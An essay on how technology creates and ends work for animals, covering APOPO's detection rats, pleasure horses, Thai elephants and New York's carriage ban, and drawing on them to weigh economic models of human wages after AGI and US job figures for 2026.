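Technology can create new jobs for animals as well as for people. In 1997, the Belgian charity APOPO began to study whether African giant pouched rats could detect landmines, according to *Machine Learning for Prediction of Tuberculosis Detection*. The rats live for about eight years in captivity and weigh around 1.2 kilograms, too little to set off a mine. They learn to associate a click with food, then to search along a grid and scratch the ground when they smell explosives.

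Mine-detecting rats ignore scrap metal, while a metal detector reacts to every nail and tin can, and a deminer has to treat each one as a possible mine. APOPO says that a rat can search an area the size of a tennis court in 30 minutes, while a person with a metal detector might need up to four days, presumably when the ground is full of scrap. Between August 2021 and February 2025, a rat called Ronin found 109 mines in Cambodia, a record for a rat, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Super Sniffing Rat Sets a New World Record*. The rats work for about half an hour a day, and CBS News' *Rat named Ronin breaks world record for sniffing out wartime landmines* reports that APOPO looks after them when they retire.

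APOPO's rats also screen for tuberculosis by sniffing sputum (coughed-up mucus) from patients whom clinics have already tested. If the rats flag a sample that the clinic found negative, a laboratory rechecks it. In Tanzania and Ethiopia, the rats screened samples from 50,427 people in 2025 and helped find 3,103 cases that clinics had missed, according to APOPO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). A rat can check 100 samples in under 20 minutes.

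The rats flag roughly one in four people who do not have tuberculosis. *Rats sniff out pulmonary tuberculosis from sputum*, an analysis of seven studies covering 24,600 patients, found a per-patient sensitivity of 81.3 per cent and specificity of 73.4 per cent. The false alarms are acceptable because a laboratory checks the result before anyone starts treatment. A laboratory that retested every sample could find at least as many cases, but the rats greatly reduce the number it has to test.

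The tuberculosis rats have so far remained useful as machines have improved. Clinics in both countries are replacing microscopes with molecular tests, which detect the bacterium's DNA. In Dar es Salaam in 2024, the rats raised the number of cases found by 59 per cent at clinics that used microscopes and by 44 per cent at those with molecular tests. The difference suggests that the rats add less as the clinic's own test improves.

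So technology and new needs can create jobs for animals, but only a few. APOPO raised 56 rat pups in 2025 for all its programmes, whereas American farms once needed more than a million foals a year. Its teams of rats, dogs and people in Cambodia found 327 landmines in 2025. Deminers around the world destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines that year, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026). The new work also went to a species that had never had a job, and did not help the horses and pigeons that had lost theirs.

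These jobs depend on donors as well as on the animals' ability. When money ran short in Azerbaijan, a sponsor paid for the upkeep of APOPO's mine-detecting rats until a new project could use them. APOPO is also adding new kinds of work for rats. Some have found ivory in airport trials, and others are learning to search collapsed buildings in Türkiye while wearing small electronic backpacks. APOPO's American branch has also raised money to test drones that detect mines.

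### What protects a job that rests on ability

An animal has a niche that rests on ability when no available machine can do the whole job to the standard the customer needs. Cheaper machines do not threaten such a niche, but more capable ones do. If a job needs several abilities, and machines reach the required standard in the first at time $t_1$, in the second at $t_2$, and so on, the niche lasts until

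$$T = \max(t_1, t_2, \ldots, t_n)$$

The date of replacement, $T$, therefore depends on which of the required abilities machines gain last. A canary's job needed one ability, so $T$ was the year mines got a good gas detector. A search dog has to smell, cross rough ground, follow commands, ignore distractions and behave consistently enough for its handler to trust it. A drone can already cross the ground faster and an electronic nose can detect some of the same vapours, but the dog keeps its job until one affordable system does everything well enough.

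Needing several abilities protects a job more if machines acquire those abilities separately. Suppose machines have a 90 per cent chance of mastering any given ability by a certain year. A job that needs only one ability then has a 10 per cent chance of surviving until that year. If a job needs five, and progress in each is independent, the chance that machines master all five is $0.9^5$, or about 59 per cent, so the job has a 41 per cent chance of surviving. But if a single advance brings all five at once, the job's chance of surviving is again 10 per cent.

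The formula also assumes that the job stays the same, but the pit ponies' job changed. A customer can change the workplace so that the job no longer requires the most difficult ability, as mines did with conveyors and farmers do with cattle collars.

### Is human versatility safer?

People combine far more abilities than any dog. A nurse notices that a patient looks paler than yesterday, turns him over without hurting him, calms his daughter and takes responsibility for what happens. AI may do one of these things very well and still be unable to replace the nurse. People can also change jobs without a breeder or trainer, and can often teach themselves what the new job requires. If AI continues to do some tasks well and others badly, people can keep moving to the ones it does badly.

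The electronic nose gives this argument some support, because software caused only some of its limitations. Neugut and Neugut found that instruments with more sensors, up to about 15, detected more cancers. A better machine-learning model can extract more information from a sensor's readings, but it cannot detect a vapour that the sensor didn't register. Human hands and skin may be similarly hard to match, even for an AI that reasons better than any person.

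The argument against relying on versatility is that AI can gain many abilities at once, while earlier machines gained them one at a time. The gas detector did not improve the radio, and neither could help a tractor weed maize. A general AI model can get better at writing, planning, reading images and controlling a robot in the same year, so the five abilities in the example would arrive closer together. AI may also help engineers build the sensors and hands that are still missing. Versatility can therefore protect people only until AGI arrives, or until robots catch up if they lag behind it.

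Employers can also divide human work more easily than a farmer could divide a horse's. A hospital could give monitoring to sensors, lifting to a machine and paperwork to AI, and hire fewer nurses for the remaining work.

The case against seems stronger for the long run, although versatility could still give people many more years of work than any single skill would. People could also be replaced faster than dogs would be. A police force that wants another good detection dog has to start again with a new animal, and most candidates fail. But once an AI system can do a job, its developer can copy it, though physical work also needs robots.

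## Animals kept for their own sake

Once mines had a good gas detector, nobody paid extra to have a canary give the warning. But people still pay to watch horses race, although motorcycles are faster, and tourists in New York pay for slow carriage rides when they could take a taxi. Their demand is for the worker as such, meaning they pay because a particular kind of being does the work or is itself the attraction, and not for the output alone. This kind of demand supports millions of American horses and most of Thailand's captive elephants, decades after the work that used to pay for their upkeep ended.

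### Wanting the horse and wanting the work

Oxen in northern Ghana have work because they plough a little more cheaply than hired tractors, and search dogs have work because no machine can do their whole job. The farmers and police forces that use them would switch to a machine that did the job as well for less money. Racegoers would not, because they want the animal itself, not just a job that it does more cheaply or better than a machine.

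Suppose a machine does a job at price $m$ and an animal does it equally well at cost $c$. A customer who would pay $s$ extra to have the animal do it will choose the animal if

$$c < m + s$$

For the ox, $s$ is zero, so it keeps its work only while it is cheaper than the tractor. Now suppose a tourist would pay up to $70 more for a trip round the park with a horse than for one in an electric carriage. If the trips cost $100 and $40 (both prices are invented), the tourist will take the horse. If the electric carriage drops to $10, the same tourist will take that instead, while liking horses as much as before. A mild preference for the animal therefore only delays the animal's replacement. Lasting protection requires $s$ to exceed the animal's whole cost, as it does for someone who keeps a pony for pleasure and would not want a machine at any price.

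Many animals are protected both by their usefulness and by people's affection for them. A shepherd may keep a dog because it is better than a drone at moving a stubborn ewe, and also out of fondness. It is hard to tell which reason matters more until drones can do the job as well.

### Farmers kept their old horses but did not replace them

Affection for horses already played a part while tractors were replacing them. Olmstead and Rhode note that many farmers kept their old horses after buying a tractor, and they believe this slowed the changeover. Their evidence comes from a government study of what happened to the animals. In 1940, 314,000 horses and mules disappeared from American farms, but federally inspected meat plants slaughtered only 19,000, or about 6 per cent. The share slaughtered rose in the late 1940s and early 1950s but never reached half. Most of the meat went into dog and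 cat food.

These figures fit the idea that farmers were attached to their horses, but they do not prove it. They leave out animals that farmers shot or sent to uninspected slaughterhouses. Some farmers may have kept an old horse because it was still useful for odd jobs and would not have fetched much from a butcher. On the other hand, 314,000 is probably the net fall in numbers, since a herd of well over ten million ageing animals must have lost more than that to natural causes alone. If so, less than 6 per cent of the animals lost went to these plants.

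This kind of attachment protects a particular animal only until it dies. A farmer could be fond of an old mare and still have no reason to breed from her. Since the 1920s, breeders had been rearing too few foals to maintain the horse population. Horses could remain numerous only if people wanted new ones.

### The recovery in horse numbers

People who wanted horses for riding, showing and racing provided that demand. The number of horses and mules on American farms had fallen below 3 million by 1960. In January 1999 the Department of Agriculture counted 5.3 million horses and related animals, and Olmstead and Rhode report that owners kept almost all of them for recreation.

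The 1960 figure covers only farms, where the 1999 count found just over 3.2 million animals, so the like-for-like increase was modest rather than a near doubling. The bigger change was in what the animals were for. Working horses continued to disappear after 1960, and by 1999 about as many horses kept for pleasure had replaced them on farms, with another 2 million elsewhere.

The most recent national figure is 6.65 million, from the American Horse Council's *2023 Economic Impact Study*. The council is a trade association, and its surveys give much higher numbers than the government's:

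| Year | Government count | Industry survey |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | under 3 million (farms only) | |
| 1999 | 5.3 million (3.2 million on farms) | |
| 2005 | | 9.2 million |
| 2017 | | 7.2 million |
| 2023 | | 6.65 million |

The number of American horses cannot have risen by almost 4 million between 1999 and 2005. The industry surveys are meant to include every backyard pony, according to Northwest Horse Source's *American Horse Council Foundation Begins Work on 2028 National Economic Impact Study*, so most of that increase must come from a difference in how horses were counted. In the industry's own surveys, the number fell by 28 per cent in eighteen years. The recovery from 1960 is real but seems to have ended some time ago.

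Few of these horses do the old jobs. In the 2005 survey, as reported by US Equestrian, 42 per cent were used for recreation, 29 per cent for showing, 9 per cent for racing and 19 per cent for all other purposes. In 2023 the American Horse Council put the total economic impact of racing, recreation and competition at $36 billion to $37 billion each, and that of traditional working horses at $6.4 billion.

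### Who survived

The new owners wanted different kinds of horses from the previous owners. Farmers in the east of England had bred the Suffolk Punch, a heavy horse, to pull ploughs through clay. In 1966 its breeders registered only nine foals, and it is still one of Britain's rarest breeds. The Percheron, a French breed, had been the most popular heavy horse in America, but in 1954 American breeders registered just 85.

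Meanwhile the American Quarter Horse, a quick, compact animal suited to short races and herding cattle, thrived. Its breeders founded their association in 1940, when tractors already supplied most of the power on American farms. By 2005 there were 3.3 million Quarter Horses, more than all the horses and mules on American farms in 1960. They made up 36 per cent of the horses in the survey, and Thoroughbreds, the main racing breed, another 14 per cent. Some Quarter Horses still work cattle, so the breed owes part of its success to its ability at that work.

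Heavy horses had been valued mainly for their strength, which became a drawback after mechanization. A Suffolk can weigh nearly a tonne, needs a lot of feed, and is larger and stronger than most people want for leisure riding. The heavy breeds survived partly because some customers had unusual reasons for wanting them. Breweries used them in advertising, enthusiasts entered them in ploughing matches, and many Amish farmers in the United States kept using them because their religious rules discourage tractors in the fields.

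Dogs went through a similar sorting. Collies and terriers became popular pets as their farm work declined, but few people wanted turnspit dogs once they were no longer needed to turn roasting spits. Turnspit dogs were long-bodied and crooked-legged, and Victorian writers thought them ugly.

Ceremony can create very firm demand for animals, but only for a few. In 2023 the US Army stopped using horses to draw coffins at Arlington National Cemetery, after two of the horses had died in 2022. Motor hearses could carry the coffins, but the Army spent two years buying horses and improving their care so that it could start again in 2025. Because these horses are kept for ceremony, a change in military custom would threaten their role, but a cheaper hearse would not.

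### Thailand's elephants after the logging ban

Thailand had an estimated 100,000 captive elephants in the early 1900s, almost all of them in logging, according to *Changing trends in elephant camp management in northern Thailand*. After floods that followed deforestation, the government banned logging nationwide in January 1989, and thousands of elephants lost their work at once. They are a useful comparison with horses because a law ended their work, rather than a better machine.

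By 1985, four years before the ban, the number of elephants had already fallen by about 97 per cent, to 3,400, so the ban does not explain why there are so few. *Changing trends* attributes the fall to the logging that the elephants helped with, which destroyed the forests and so removed the need for elephants.

After the ban, many mahouts (elephant handlers) took their animals to Bangkok and other cities to beg for food and entertain tourists. The elephants were badly fed and lived in poor conditions. Tourist camps later gave most of them a steadier living. According to *Physiological changes in captive elephants in northern Thailand*, the country now has about 3,500 captive elephants, about 95 per cent of them privately owned and mostly working in tourism. That total is close to the number shortly before the ban.

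Myanmar's timber elephants were better protected when the government suspended logging for a year in 2016. Many belonged to a state timber company, which kept caring for them and opened some of its camps to visitors.

Returning to the forest was not a realistic alternative in Thailand. *Animal Tourism*, which draws on the views of Thai keepers, reports that forest had shrunk from 60 per cent of the country's land to 25 per cent by 1998, and that domesticated elephants may not roam in national forests. Mahouts saw that tourism paid for food and medical care they could not otherwise provide. Some would still have preferred to raise an elephant in the forest, as earlier generations had.

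Thailand's ban on international travel in April 2020 showed the danger of depending on tourism, as every elephant camp closed. *Effect of the COVID-19 pandemic and international travel ban* surveyed 30 camps with more than 400 elephants. Camps cut the animals' food and laid off staff, so mahouts who had looked after one elephant now looked after two. *Metabolic profiles of captive Asian elephants* reports that the average elephant's daily walk fell from about 4 kilometres to at most 1, and that in 77 per cent of camps elephants spent more than 21 hours a day on a chain. The survey relied on interviews with camp owners and staff, who had little reason to overstate how poorly they treated the animals.

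The camps' customers could not come, although the elephants had not changed and nobody had found a substitute for them. The elephants still needed food, and the camps had no other business that could pay for it. Horses kept by thousands of separate owners are safer in this respect, because those owners are unlikely to lose their incomes all at once.

What tourists prefer isn't always good for the animal. *Physiological changes* describes earlier research by the same group, which linked feeding by tourists (mostly bananas and sugar cane) with obesity. Elephants that gave rides had lower levels of stress hormones, apparently because they got more exercise and were in better condition. These associations don't show that an elephant is better off carrying people. But a visitor who avoids the rides out of sympathy and buys bananas for the elephant instead may not be helping it.

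Demand for an animal can also last for only part of its life. Visitors to Thailand's tiger attractions want to handle young tigers, and the keepers described in *Animal Tourism* knew that their tigers would soon be too old for this work. A tiger can live for many years after that and still needs to be fed.

### New York's carriage horses

Tourists still pay for horse-drawn carriage rides in New York's Central Park, as they have for about 160 years, but in 2026 the city decided to end the rides.

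Mayors Bill de Blasio and Eric Adams had each tried and failed to ban New York's horse carriages. In June 2026 a carriage horse bolted with a family from India, and their 18-year-old son, Romanch Mahajan, died. In July the council speaker, Julie Menin, backed a ban for the safety of residents, visitors and "the horses themselves" (New York City Council, 2026). The council passed it on 22 October by 40 votes to 7, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani signed it on 19 November (Quigley, 2026). All carriage licences will expire on 31 May 2028.

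Both sides of the dispute over the carriage ban claimed to know what was best for the horses. Christina Hansen, a driver and union representative, wanted to take her horse Sherman to a carriage business in Indiana and said Sherman loved the work. The head of a horse sanctuary said carriage owners were already sending animals to slaughter. *As Carriage Ban Nears a Vote, Questions Remain* (Vafai, 2026) reports that her evidence was city records showing that about 70 horses a year left the trade between 2005 and 2012. The records don't show that any went to slaughter.

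The new law bars owners from selling their horses for slaughter or to another carriage business, according to the summary in intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 943* (2026). During the summer, both the drivers and the director of the main campaign group against the carriages wanted the council to drop the ban on sales to carriage businesses. There is no obvious way to find out whether Sherman would be happier in Indiana or in a field, but the law already limits who can buy him.

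It is less clear who will pay for the horses' upkeep. The councillor who wrote the bill told Vafai that sanctuaries were willing to buy the horses at market value and look after them, but a representative of the sanctuaries thought the city would pay as part of a buyout. She admitted that there are more horses in need than homes for them. The largest sanctuary in the coalition had 82 horses and room for eight more. Alexus Lawson, a driver, asked in ABC News' *Facing a ban on horse-drawn carriages, Central Park's drivers fear for livelihoods* (2026), "Without a job, how can I take care of my horses?"

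Chicago, which voted for a ban in December 2020, gives some idea of what may happen. Larry Ortega, who owned eight carriage horses there, told Vafai that he spent two or three years paying for their care while he looked for homes he trusted. He sold two to a former driver with a special-events carriage business and four to acquaintances, and he still pays for the other two to live on a farm. Farmers who were attached to their animals seem to have done much the same in the 1940s. Ortega did it at some cost, since he was delivering food for part of that time. But he is one owner, and others may have had less money or patience.

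The vote also went against New York's drivers, but they could respond in ways their horses could not. Their union sued the city within minutes of the signing. The law requires the city to produce a plan by April 2027 for helping them into other work, and to consider compensating the owners. The union calls these promises far too vague, and it may be right, but the drivers could at least argue about them. The horses' interests counted only as far as people chose to speak for them, and those people disagreed with one another.

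The ban also shows that fondness for an animal can end a job as well as support it, and that the feelings of people who aren't paying customers matter too. Some people bought carriage rides because they liked horses, while others campaigned to stop the rides for the same reason. The campaigners won, with the help of a fatal accident, although most of them would never have bought a ticket.

### How much this demand can support

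Americans keep far fewer horses for their own sake than they once kept for work. The country had 6.65 million horses in 2023, about a quarter of the number of horses and mules on farms alone in 1918. The human population more than tripled over the same period, so the ratio fell from roughly one farm horse or mule for every four Americans to one horse for every fifty. A working horse's labor covered the cost of its feed, but a pleasure horse needs an owner with money and time to spare, and few of those owners want a whole team.

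More money does not necessarily mean more animals either. EquiManagement's *AHCF Announces Results of 2017 Economic Impact Study* puts the horse industry's total economic impact at $102 billion in the 2005 study, and by 2023 it had risen to $177 billion. After inflation, that is an increase of roughly a tenth, while the number of horses fell by more than a quarter. The totals include knock-on effects in other businesses, and the surveys may not be fully comparable, but they suggest that the horse world has been spending more on fewer horses. This may be good for the remaining horses, since it could mean better stables and vets, but it does not help those that breeders no longer produce.

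Owners' incomes matter as well as their tastes. A family that loses its income may have to sell a pony it loves, probably when many other families are selling too. The count dropped by 2 million between the surveys of 2005 and 2017. The 2008 recession fell in that period, but the surveys are too far apart to show how much of the drop it caused.

Animals kept for their own sake have no influence over whether or how they are kept. A racehorse and its jockey both depend on public interest in racing. While that interest lasts, the jockey can ask for a higher fee, refuse a dangerous ride or move to another stable. The horse may be the main attraction, but its owner decides how often it runs, whether it breeds, and what happens to it when it slows down. This comparison doesn't show whether people would pay for work because a human does it, but a person hired for that reason could at least negotiate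 as the jockey does.

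## Whether human work would still pay for human upkeep

A pleasure horse lives on its owner's income, but most people of working age live on what their own work earns. Comparative advantage would give them something useful to do even if AI were better at everything, but it puts no lower limit on their pay. Several economists and AI researchers have modeled wages after AGI, with results ranging from wages too low to live on to total wages higher than people would have earned without AI.

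### Barnett's case for wages below subsistence

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, treats AGI as a huge increase in the supply of labour. He starts from a standard formula for an economy's output:

$$Y = A L^a K^b$$

$L$ is labour, $K$ is capital such as factories and roads, and $A$ is the level of technology. The exponents $a$ and $b$ lie between 0 and 1. In a competitive market, the wage equals the output that one more worker adds:

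$$w = a A L^{a-1} K^b$$

Because $a$ is less than 1, extra labour lowers the wage unless capital or technology grows too. If $a$ is two-thirds and AGI multiplies the supply of labour by ten while everything else stays the same, wages fall by 54 per cent.

Barnett thinks wages could fall below what people need to live on soon after AGI arrives, because the world's computing power doubles every few years, faster than anyone could double the American railway network. But AGI could also help build railways and invent better technology, so he thinks wages could just as well hold up or rise for many years.

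Barnett's long-run argument depends on resources that investment cannot increase, mainly land and energy. If land has an exponent of 0.1 in the production function and the exponents of labour and capital add up to 0.9, then growing both labour and capital a thousandfold on the same land halves wages unless technology improves. Technology has improved fast enough to outweigh this effect since the Industrial Revolution, but Barnett argues that it cannot do so forever. Productivity growth of just 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about $10^{129}$, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

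Before the Industrial Revolution, subsistence set a floor on wages. If wages fell below it, workers starved, and the scarcity of labour pushed wages back up. With AGI, the floor becomes the cost of running an AI, which could be far less than a person needs to live. Horses were in this position once tractors could do their work, because what a farmer would pay for a day's ploughing depended on the cost of a tractor, not the cost of hay.

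Barnett puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. These guesses allow for laws that protect human workers, customers who prefer to hire people, and reluctance to trust AI with management. He stresses that people could still live well on dividends, welfare payments or charity.

Barnett's argument supports the direction of the change better than the dates. The 30,000-year calculation shows that technology must reach a limit, but not when. If productivity could still rise a millionfold, it would reach the limit in 53 years at 30 per cent annual growth, but in nearly 1,400 years at 1 per cent. The odds for 2125 therefore depend on AGI speeding up growth enormously, or on a shortage of ordinary capital lasting much longer than he seems to expect.

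### Were horses and tractors perfect substitutes?

Barnett's model also assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour. The economics blogger Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, rejects that assumption and gives three differences between people and horses. People and AIs are imperfect substitutes, while horses and engines were nearly perfect ones. People can use new technology and capital, such as tractors, which horses can't operate. And people own the AIs, so they can spend the gains on things other people make. We can test the first two differences against the history of farming.

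Two workers are perfect substitutes if one can replace the other at the same rate in every task. If an AI that is a perfect substitute for people can replace ten software engineers, it can also replace ten mechanics or ten piano teachers. An AI that can replace 1,000 engineers but only two economists is an imperfect substitute, even though it is better than a person at both jobs. Economists measure how easily one kind of worker can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, which is roughly the percentage by which employers shift the mix of the two when their relative cost changes by 1 per cent. It is infinite for perfect substitutes. Tabarrok notes that it is just under 2 for high-skilled and low-skilled people, so he doubts that AI could be a perfect substitute for either.

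He thinks engines were "pretty much just 100x better than horses at all of their tasks," but this was not true of tractors for most of the changeover. Early tractors were useful for ploughing but not for many other jobs, so most farms that bought one kept some horses. Manuelli and Seshadri estimate the elasticity of substitution between horses and tractors at about 5.5, which makes horses and tractors closer substitutes than two groups of workers, but still far from perfect ones.

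Tractors were still poor at weeding between 1915 and 1925, which kept horses in work, but the price of a horse halved anyway. Tabarrok allows that human work could lose value in a similar way. He argues that more AI always lets a person produce more, because the person's work frees AI for what it does best, but that the price of what people produce may fall by more than their output rises.

How easily machines replace workers can also change. Engineers kept redesigning the tractor until it could do the horse's remaining jobs, so the elasticity of substitution between groups of human workers is weak evidence of how easily a future AI could replace people. Tabarrok would worry most if robots advanced quickly while AI's intelligence stagnated. Fairly expensive robots with human-like intelligence could then replace many workers without making society much richer.

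Tabarrok's point about technology is stronger. Human wages have risen even though the supply of human labour has grown enormously, because technology and capital grew faster. But horses also benefited from technology and capital, such as canals and railways, until the money started going to engines instead. A farmer with $395 to spend in 1922 could have bought better equipment for the horses or a Fordson tractor. Being able to use machines may therefore not be enough to sustain human wages unless it also remains worthwhile to buy machines for people to use.

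### When capital can work without people

A simple model shows when that would be worthwhile. Suppose an economy can make the same goods in two ways:

$$Y = A_h L^a K_h^{1-a} + A_r K_r$$

The first term is production by $L$ people using capital $K_h$. The second is fully automated production, which uses only capital $K_r$, such as robots and data centres. $A_h$ and $A_r$ are the levels of technology in each. Investors can move capital freely, so they shift it until an extra dollar earns the same in both:

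$$(1-a) A_h \left(\frac{L}{K_h}\right)^{a} = A_r$$

This fixes how much capital each person works with:

$$\frac{K_h}{L} = \left(\frac{(1-a)A_h}{A_r}\right)^{1/a}$$

The wage is the output that one more person adds, $a A_h (K_h/L)^{1-a}$. Putting in the amount of capital per person gives

$$w \propto \left(\frac{A_h}{A_r^{\,1-a}}\right)^{1/a}$$

The wage therefore holds steady only if $A_h$ grows at $(1-a)$ times the rate of $A_r$. Let $1-a$ be one-third, which is roughly the share of income that has gone to capital in rich countries, and let $A_h$ grow by 2 per cent a year. Wages then hold steady if $A_r$ grows by about 6 per cent a year, and fall if it grows faster:

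| Years | Wage if $A_r$ grows 6% a year | 10% a year | 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 100 | 91 | 60 |
| 10 | 101 | 84 | 36 |
| 20 | 101 | 70 | 13 |
| 30 | 102 | 58 | 5 |

Wages fall by 1.8 per cent a year when $A_r$ grows by 10 per cent, and by nearly 10 per cent a year when it grows by 30 per cent. If subsistence were a quarter of the starting wage, wages would fall to it after about 77 years in the slower case and 14 years in the faster one.

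Wages fall even though human-run production improves by 2 per cent a year, because investors move capital away from people. With $A_r$ growing by 10 per cent a year, each worker has 68 per cent less capital after ten years. Wages hold up better in work that needs little equipment. If capital's share, $1-a$, were only a tenth, wages would still rise by about 1 per cent a year.

The table starts when automated production is already good enough to attract some capital. Before then, $A_r$ could grow very fast without affecting wages, because capital would still earn more when used with human workers.

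Adding land and energy to the model would make the outlook worse, while adding anything that only people can make would improve it. The model also treats $A_h$ and $A_r$ as independent, although AI could make people more productive too. Tabarrok's optimism depends on the hope that it will do so fast enough. If $A_r$ grew by 30 per cent a year, $A_h$ would have to grow by about 9 per cent, several times the usual pace in rich countries. Labour income in the model in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) similarly depends on whether AI makes people more productive at the tasks that still need them faster than those tasks run out.

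### Wages that rise before they collapse

Some human work is harder to automate than other work. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides work into tiny tasks that need different amounts of computation. Machines take over the simplest tasks first, then more complex ones. The tasks are complements, so the economy can't grow much without more of all of them.

At first, automation raises wages. Machines do the simple tasks cheaply, people concentrate on the rest, and the work that only people can do becomes the bottleneck. Later, the same number of people crowd into very few tasks and their labour stops being scarce. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, there is ten times as much capital as labour and the tasks are strong complements. Their formula then gives these wages:

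| Share of tasks automated | Wage (1 = no automation) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 |
| 80% | 6.6 |
| 83% | 6.7 |
| 87% | 4.4 |
| 90% | 1.6 |
| 91% or more | 1.0 |

Wages rise almost sevenfold, then lose the entire gain as automation spreads from 83 to 91 per cent of tasks. Someone judging only by wages would be most confident just before the fall. British horse prices also rose in the railway age, a few decades before engines replaced horses.

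The table holds the amount of capital constant, but in reality automation encourages investment, and more capital makes human labour scarce again. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and the accumulation of capital, and simulate several versions. If machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, wages rise forever. If they take over every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. If a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks for people, wages also collapse, but they start to recover around the ninth year, once there is enough new capital.

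With Korinek and Suh's numbers, a collapse in these simulations cuts the wage to about 36 per cent of its starting level, so someone who earned $60,000 would earn about $21,000. That would be a disaster for most households, but it is still above subsistence. The outlook worsens when Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource, such as minerals, that receives 10 per cent of income. Wages then peak after about ten years, even though some tasks always remain for people. This supports Barnett's emphasis on land and energy.

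### Wages tied to the cost of computing power

The Yale economist Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more hopeful about wages, although he too assumes that AI will eventually be able to do all work. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, as may be true of energy production and science. He calls other work, such as hospitality or design, supplementary because the economy can keep growing without more of it. AI eventually takes on all bottleneck work, but people may keep doing some supplementary work because computing power is more useful elsewhere.

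In this economy, no worker earns more than the cost of the computing power that could do the same work. Wages stay above zero but no longer rise with the size of the economy, and labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at $10^{21}$ operations a second and a human brain's at $10^{16}$ to $10^{18}$, so all the world's computers could match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. Human work therefore looks very hard to replace for now, although AI need not copy the brain operation by operation, and one long-run estimate of computing capacity he cites is $10^{54}$ operations a second.

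Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AGI. If some of them moved to a zone without AI and produced things in the old way, they would earn the old wages. If a competitive economy employs them elsewhere, they must be adding at least as much value there. He acknowledges that the argument holds only if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. Workers in the zone would also need land, energy and minerals, and would have to compete with the owners of AI for them.

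The fate of horses shows how much that condition matters. The same reasoning would imply that tractors could not have made horses less valuable as a group, because horses could have kept working on farms without engines. But those farms needed land and drivers, which were worth more when used with tractors. Horses still work on some Amish farms without tractors, but only because the farmers control the land and have religious reasons not to switch.

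Restrepo answers that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that even if it did not, wages and rents combined would still rise. The second point would reassure a family that owns its house and some land, but not one that rents.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo, doubt that workers would gain. Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, but today's economy is already partly automated. The difference matters in Korinek and Suh's example, where wages at full automation are no lower than with no automation but 85 per cent below their peak. Thompson and colleagues also point out that the owners of AI could gain enough political power to pay workers less than the value their work adds.

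They expect the changeover to be slow, because many tasks would cost far more to do with AI than with people. They cite a 2024 study of computer vision, which found that employing people would remain cheaper for many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. That may be less true of general AI models, which can spread their development costs over many jobs. Restrepo thinks the speed of the change depends on what holds automation back. If the limit is computing power, wages adjust gradually, but if it is what AI can do, a skill can suddenly lose much of its value when AI masters the last task that needs it. The Farmall tractor similarly made horses dispensable on maize farms when it took over weeding.

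A single exception to full automation could change the result. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) supposes that machines can never do one essential physical task. Labour then keeps a fixed share of income, so wages grow along with the economy. That is a strong assumption, and the fixed share depends on the particular formula for output. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that the remaining tasks would stay human. When people do the work that AI does badly, they produce data from which AI can learn to do it, whereas engineers did not build tractors from recordings of horses. If tasks are complements, wages eventually stagnate.

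Wages may rise further before any collapse. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that more automation would raise average wages even as labour's share of income fell, though wages could fall in some sectors. Wages could still collapse later, as they do in Korinek and Suh's model after rising for most of the transition.

Human bargaining power may depend less on the wage than on how much the economy would suffer if people stopped working. Restrepo writes that if half of all workers stopped today, the economy would collapse, but in an AGI world "we would not be missed."

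### Coal or horse?

Engines made horse breeders poorer and coal owners richer. The journalist Annie Lowrey asked in the *Atlantic* whether you are coal or a horse, and DeLong took up her question in March 2026 in *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s*.

Steam engines turned about 0.5 per cent of coal's energy into useful work in 1750 and 20 per cent by 1900, so a tonne of coal could do forty times as much. People burned far more coal rather than less, because cheap power had so many new uses. The economist William Stanley Jevons described this effect, now called the Jevons paradox, in 1865.

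The paradox holds only if demand grows faster than efficiency. When engines become forty times as efficient, people burn more coal only if they want more than forty times as much work done. Likewise, if AI makes a programmer ten times as productive, employers need more programmers only if customers want more than ten times as much software. DeLong thinks demand for software has grown faster than programmers' productivity so far. In the short and medium run, he compares software engineers, many analysts, and some doctors and designers to coal. In the longer run, he expects any job to be at risk of becoming like the horse's, as people's needs are met and machines improve.

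Horses were also like coal while railways raised the demand for them. A worker can complement one generation of machines and be replaced by the next. Coal had a further advantage because coal-fired engines could not run without it, whereas AGI could by definition run without human workers.

### The American job market in 2026

Little of this has shown up in employment yet. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that American companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. In June the bank estimated that AI was reducing employment in affected industries by a net 11,000 or so jobs a month. Construction jobs linked to data centres had risen by 319,000 more than the industry's normal trend since 2022, but that work ends when the buildings are finished.

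The number of planned job cuts that employers blame on AI varies widely from month to month. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, counted a record 38,579 in May but only 1,265 in October. These counts depend on what employers choose to say, and they miss companies that simply stop hiring. Only a quarter of American workplaces use AI so far, and another 28 per cent expect to within six months.

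*US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that US employers cut 6,000 jobs overall that month, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Unemployment still fell to 4.0 per cent, because 178,000 people left the labour force. Hourly wages had risen by 3 per cent in a year and prices by 3.7 per cent, so the average hour of work bought slightly less than it had a year earlier. Horse prices fell before horse numbers did, so wages are worth watching. But inflation has many causes, and one year's figures cannot link this fall in real wages to AI.

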